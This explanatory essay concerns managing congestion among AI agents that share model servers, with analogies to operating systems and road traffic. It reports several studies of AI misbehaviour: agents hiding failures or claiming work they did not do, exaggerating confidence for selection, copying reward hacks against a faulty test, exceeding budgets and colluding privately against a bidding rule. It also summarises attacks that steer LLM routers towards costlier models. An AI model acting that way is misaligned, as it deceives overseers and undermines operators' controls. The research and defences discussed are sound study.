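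Operating systems are probably the best model when one owner controls all the agents. Their designers faced the cache problem in the 1960s, when computers that ran too many programs spent most of their time moving data in and out of memory. In 1968 Peter Denning proposed estimating each program's "working set", the memory it is actively using, and running only as many programs as fit. BASIN follows nearly the same principle, but uses predicted conversation length instead of memory pages. Because the shortage is one of memory, operating systems are probably a better guide to managing a model server's cache than roads or packet networks.

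Operating systems also offer many ways to order work once it has entered, which the other two fields stress less. But an operating system can stop a program at any moment and resume it exactly where it left off, whereas an agent can pause only between calls, and its cached text may be gone when it resumes. HiveMind controls only access to the model service, so two agents that edit the same file still collide. The version that Agyemang and colleagues tested also cannot control agents on another machine under the same account.

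Near the point of collapse, controlling the rate of entry matters most. In Valse and Jannesari's experiments, one server already prioritised requests with more of their text in the cache. It left the trap on its own in four of nine runs, and in all nine when a cap held sessions back. Better routing would help only if another server had room. Further from collapse, the choice of endpoint and the order of service determine how much capacity goes to the jobs that need it most.

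Ordering jobs well takes information that a provider serving many customers may not have. Maestro learns how long jobs take from past workflows. A provider could do the same with its customers' past traffic. It could also ask customers how long and how urgent each job is, but then it would have to decide whether to believe them.

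## Tests in which guidance is gamed or ignored

Traffic guidance can fail even when its logic is sound. Somebody may feed it false data about the roads or endpoints, users may misstate their needs to get better treatment, or people may ignore good advice. Each failure needs its own remedy. For example, better measurement exposes a fake traffic jam but doesn't make drivers follow signs.

### Traffic jams that didn't exist

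Navigation apps estimate traffic speeds from their users' phones, so anyone who can supply misleading location data can change the map. In 2014 students at the Technion in Israel made the navigation app Waze display a traffic jam that didn't exist. In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert pulled 99 second-hand phones through Berlin in a handcart, and Google Maps showed the nearly empty streets as jammed.

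*Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2015) tested how easily simulated cars could make Waze report a false traffic jam. A Sybil is one of many fake identities controlled by a single person. The researchers ran their tests on remote roads in the small hours and stopped whenever a real Waze user came near. On an empty road, one simulated slow car was always enough for Waze to mark congestion, and Waze then sent a test user on a detour. With 1,000 simulated cars on a single server, the jam appeared within five minutes and lasted for the whole hour of the test. When fast and slow cars disagreed, Waze's estimate leaned towards the larger group, so a false jam is harder to create on a road with many honest drivers.

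Wang and colleagues proposed that phones confirm each other's presence when their cars pass within Wi-Fi range, which builds up a network over time. Fake cars are never near real ones, so they connect to real users only through phones that the attacker carries around. In simulations with 10,000 honest users and 1,000 fake cars, the attacker needed at least 500 real phones to make detection no better than guessing. The defence therefore makes a large attack expensive, but a small one like Weckert's would probably have passed the check, because the phones were real and on the street.

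Agents face a similar risk if they share a board where each one posts how long it waited. A client could post falsely long waits for a server it wants to keep for itself. An operator that owns the server can avoid this by measuring the queue directly.

Measurement is also safer than relying on agents' reports when no agent means to cheat. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 widely used agents in environments with deliberate faults, and all of them sometimes hid a failure or claimed to have done something they hadn't. A lead agent that asks its helpers whether they have finished with a test server should therefore also check the server.

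### Requests that pick their own model

A model router sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. It chooses based on the request itself, which the user writes.

Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, tested whether users could get more requests sent to a stronger model by altering the wording without changing what they asked for. They set four open-source routers to send about half of the requests to the stronger model. With full knowledge of the router, they raised the stronger model's share from 43–81% to 88–100%. Without that knowledge, the results varied widely. On a set of multiple-choice questions, 16% to 82% of the requests that would have gone to the weaker model went to the stronger one.

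They also tried 40 alterations on commercial services, using 72 questions:

| Service | Effect of the altered requests |
|---|---|
| Unify | 79–91% of the weaker model's requests moved to the stronger one, and costs rose 1.7-fold |
| NotDiamond | 15–21% moved |
| OpenRouter | 9 of the 40 alterations moved every request, which raised costs more than eightfold, and the rest moved none |

The answers were mostly no worse than before, and were better where the two models differed a lot in quality. A user could therefore get the expensive model's answers at the cheap model's price, or run up somebody else's bill. The commercial tests date from late 2024, and the services may have changed since. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, January 2026) found the same four open-source routers still easy to steer, especially towards more expensive models.

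When clients steer the router, they also cause congestion. Suppose clients send 180 requests a minute and the router passes half of them, 90, to a strong model that can handle 100. If a tenth of the clients steer all their requests to that model, it receives 99 a minute. By the textbook queue formula, the average response time rises from 6 seconds to 60.

Detectors can catch altered requests, but not reliably. Shafran and colleagues tested a filter for unnatural text that caught 97% of them and wrongly flagged 3% of normal requests. When they made the alterations read more naturally, the same filter caught none. A detector trained by Zhang and colleagues caught over 99%, with under 2.5% false alarms, but they tested it on existing attacks, and new ones might get past it too. If only one request in a thousand is altered, a 2.5% false alarm rate flags about 25 honest requests for each altered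 one. An operator would therefore do better to send flagged requests to the cheaper model than to refuse them.

Shafran and colleagues also suggest limiting how much of each user's traffic may go to the strong model. The limit caps the gain from steering, so it needs no detector, but it penalises users whose questions really are hard. It also fails if one person can open many accounts, which was the problem on Waze.

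### Claims about urgency

No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether AI agents overstate urgency when doing so gets them served sooner. The nearest evidence concerns confidence. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six agents each offered a result for a web search, and a coordinator picked the two with the highest stated confidence. When the agents learned that being selected would be rewarded, they raised their confidence by an average of 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a neutral repeat of the question. Among those that could get past the cutoff by exaggerating, 95.8% did.

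A penalty for inaccurate reports reduced the average exaggeration to 0.070, but 51.6% of the agents still crossed the cutoff. This is because the penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, while an agent gets the full reward for selection as soon as it crosses the cutoff. If selection is worth 0.05 and the penalty for exaggerating by d is d², an agent gains from any exaggeration of up to 0.22 that gets it selected, and an agent just below the cutoff needs only a tiny one.

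The agents in these tests had a calculator that showed the payoff of every possible report. With only the accuracy penalty, 75.3% crossed. Charging each selected agent exactly what its selection was worth removed the incentive to cross, and only 2.1% did. When agents were also charged for the loss they caused to those they displaced, 0.8% crossed.

This remedy would be harder to use for urgency. A coordinator can check later whether a search result was relevant, but it rarely learns whether a client's deadline was real. The coordinator also has to know what selection is worth to each agent, which is what is in dispute for urgent jobs. When that value was off by only 5%, the better scheme chose the same agents as honest reports would in 46.5% of cases. Checking one report in ten keeps the incentives right on average, but it made the variance of the payments 15 to 30 times as large as when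 every report was checked. The theory of truthful reports in the earlier section avoids some of these problems, but only for users who report a trip and not its urgency.

How much agents gain by lying also depends on the allocation rule. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents that misreported their preferences under one well-known matching rule got partners they liked better, partly at the expense of others. Under another rule, few gained and some ended up worse off. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tested models in an auction where honest bidding is each bidder's best strategy, and only some models bid honestly.

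*SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) is the most realistic competition so far. It gave five coding agents separate tasks, private deadlines and 1,000 credits each, but only one machine on which to run programs. The agents bid for time on it and could also argue their case. Depending on the model, up to 15% of negotiation rounds contained claims that nobody could check, some of which may have been true.

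Having to pay made agents' urgency more visible, at least at first. In groups running the model GLM-5.3, agents close to their deadline bid an average of 101 credits on the first task, while the others bid 46. By the third task, agents close to their deadline bid 70 and the others bid 225. Kumar and colleagues think that agents near their deadline had learned to recognise when they could no longer finish. A low bid can therefore come from an agent with plenty of time or from one that has given up.

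### Drivers asked to take the longer road

Even when the operator is honest and the data are accurate, users may ignore advice, especially if following it helps others but leaves them worse off. Mariska van Essen and colleagues tested this with a survey and a field experiment around the Dutch city of Enschede.

The survey asked 211 people to imagine a 28-minute commute and a message from the road authority recommending a route 3 or 7 minutes longer. For five weeks in early 2017, 28 commuters in the field experiment received advice on their phones before driving to work. On two days a week the advice was to take a detour to ease congestion, and on the other days to take their usual route.

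| Situation | Drivers who took the recommended route |
|---|---|
| Detour, survey (comparable questions) | 57% |
| Detour, intention stated before the field experiment | 41% |
| Detour, actual trips | 31% |
| Usual route, actual trips | 88% |

Drivers took the detour less often than they said they would, but those who said they would take it did so 56% of the time, compared with 17% for the others. In the survey, explaining the purpose of the detour worked better than only recommending it. The field experiment was too small to confirm this, as it included only 116 trips on which a driver had received advice to take the detour.

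The drivers' reasons were more about doubt than selfishness. Only 3 of 13 people who gave a reason for refusing said the detour took too much time. Others saw no heavy traffic on their usual route or doubted that their own choice would make a difference, and nobody said they didn't want to help. However, Vosough and Roncoli (2024) cite eight studies in which fewer drivers complied as the detour became longer.

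A much larger trial in Amsterdam had about 20,000 participants and gave advice designed to spread traffic across routes. *Evaluation results of the Amsterdam, Netherlands, practical trial* reported 50% compliance with advice during the trip, which the evaluators considered high. Even perfect compliance may bring only a modest gain. In *Travelers compliance with social routing advice*, van Essen and colleagues estimated that it would save 3.6% of total travel time on a real road network.

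### Limits that agents read and exceed

An operator can tell its own agents to stay within a limit and might expect them to obey more reliably than drivers do. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* with coding agents that repaired faulty programs. The agents used an open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, and ran each of 136 tasks four times under each condition.

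| Condition | Tokens per run | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No budget | 10,088 | 73.5% |
| Agent told of a 1,532-token budget, not enforced | 9,281 | 76.5% |
| Budget enforced, agent not told | 630 | 53.5% |
| Budget enforced, agent told | 609 | 57.9% |

Agents that were only told about the budget used six times as much as it allowed. They may have been unable to keep track, since language models are poor at predicting their own token use. The cause matters little to an operator trying to protect a shared quota.

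Knowing the enforced budget did not itself produce the small gain in the last row. Nabi and colleagues also added an unrelated sentence of similar length to some prompts, and those agents solved 60.7% of the tasks. Operators who test the wording of their guidance should include such a placebo, or they may credit the message with an effect that any extra sentence would have had.

Clients that belong to somebody else have less reason to follow guidance. Websites post rules for automated visitors in a file called robots.txt, but compliance is voluntary. In August 2025 the network company Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search firm, of disguising its crawlers to reach sites that had blocked them. Perplexity disputed this.

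### Cheating that spreads

Disobedience may also spread from agent to agent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one automatic test was faulty. Correct code failed that test, so agents could pass only by writing code that cheated it, which the instructions forbade. Teams shared a record of each member's submissions and whether the system had accepted them.

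| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had checked it | 34% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |

The reviewer rejected 171 of the 172 cheats it saw, but a third of the agents copied them anyway. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

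Agents did not always cheat, though. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Warnings also reduced cheating. In one test, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but this fell to 12 when one honest agent posted a warning and to 2 after a second warning. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted the cheat. In another experiment, 82% of agents then cheated despite a warning.

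These agents broke a coding rule, not a traffic limit, so applying the result to congestion is an untested inference. Vaid suggests that acceptance may act as permission, or that the record may simply show agents a method that works. Exceeding a rate limit takes no special method, so permission is probably the greater danger there. If a shared log shows that a teammate's request went through during a pause, other agents may conclude that the pause no longer applies. Agents might copy refused requests less than they copied rejected cheats, because a rejected cheat still contained code that passed the test, while a refused request gains nothing.

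### How much disobedience a system can bear

A posted limit can fail abruptly. Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a minute, and each of 100 agents would like to send two. The operator asks them to send 0.8 each, for a total of 80. Every agent that ignores the limit adds 1.2 requests a minute. The queue formula gives these response times:

| Agents ignoring the limit | Requests per minute | Average response time |
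|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 3 seconds |
| 5 | 86 | 4.3 seconds |
| 10 | 92 | 7.5 seconds |
| 15 | 98 | 30 seconds |
| 17 | 100.4 | grows without limit |

The limit works until the number of violators exceeds the spare capacity divided by the load each violator adds, here 20/1.2, or about 16. The operator could keep the total at 80 by tightening the limit for the agents that obey. With 20 violators, the other 80 agents would have to slow down to 0.5 requests a minute each, and with 40 violators, the rest would have to stop altogether. Because only the obedient agents are slowed, their owners soon have a reason to stop obeying.

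Route advice loses its benefit more gradually as compliance falls. In the earlier example with one steady and one quick endpoint, the average time is 100 seconds when all 100 agents use the quick one and 75 when half of them move. Suppose the operator advises 50 agents to move. If they comply at the same 31% rate as the Enschede drivers, 15 or 16 move and the average falls to about 87 seconds, just over half of the possible gain. At 50% compliance, the average is 81 seconds, or three-quarters of the gain. The first agents to move help most because they leave the quick endpoint when it is most crowded.

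The operator can also make up for low compliance by advising more agents. If all 100 receive the advice and 31% follow it, the average is about 79 seconds. But agents that move still wait longer than those that stay, so compliance may fall as clients notice.

The difference comes from how steeply delay rises, not from the use of advice. Advice meant to keep a server out of the last few percent of its capacity would fail as abruptly as the posted limit. These calculations also assume that agents decide independently, but copies of one model may all follow a message or all ignore it. In the two-road game, only 4% of agents took the recommended road once the tip carried a warning. A margin for 16 violators offers little protection if a new model version or a change of wording turns all 100 agents into violators.

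### What the remedies cost

Enforcing a limit at the endpoint takes the decision away from the agents. In the experiment by Nabi and colleagues, the hard cap cut the tokens used per solved task from 13,720 to 1,179 but lowered the share of tasks solved by 20 percentage points. An operator with more tasks than its tokens can cover would accept that, but one that needs a particular fault repaired would not. A quarter of the runs without a budget continued until they reached a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens, and these must have used most of that group's tokens. A looser cap would probably have removed much of the waste and stopped fewer runs that were about to succeed.

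Fixed limits also leave capacity idle when demand is uneven. If a server handles 100 requests a minute and ten clients are each entitled to a tenth of that, capacity for 70 requests goes unused every minute when only three clients are active. The operator can lend the idle share to busy clients, but it then has to reclaim that share when the owners return, perhaps by pausing agents mid-task.

A limit can also fail because the code that enforces it has a bug or because clients can open more accounts. *Concordat* (2026) describes a software framework that enforces budgets in the program that runs the agents. When one agent hands work to another, the helper's allowance comes out of the first agent's, so the two can't use the same tokens twice. An early version accepted negative allowances, which let an agent enlarge its own budget by handing work over, but the next release fixed this. Limits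 per organisation, like Anthropic's, are harder to evade than limits per account, but the provider has to know which accounts belong together.

Charging for priority does not depend on honest claims or voluntary restraint, but it favours clients with more money. In *SCARCE*, one agent in some groups started with 500 extra credits. With GLM-5.3, that agent won 45% of the rounds while it still had more than two-thirds of its budget and 11% once it had less than a third. An equal share would have been 20%. The advantage lasted with some other models.

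Agents can also avoid a price by making deals with each other. Kumar and colleagues told their agents to let bids decide who went first, but some agreed in private messages to take turns or return favours. Agents formed such alliances in 27% of rounds with GLM-5.3, 14% with Claude Opus 5 and none with the three smaller models. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three agents competed for processors and could pay for guaranteed priority. One planned an alliance with another to use up the cheap hours and leave none for the third.

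Taking turns may be efficient, and Kumar and colleagues haven't established whether these deals helped or harmed the group. But with them, the operator's price no longer determines who is served first. The alliances disappeared when the agents' memory lasted for only one round of negotiation, but that limit would impair agents that need to remember their work. Sealed bids without private messages might preserve the price's role with less harm to the agents' work, though agents that meet repeatedly could still learn to cooperate through bids alone.
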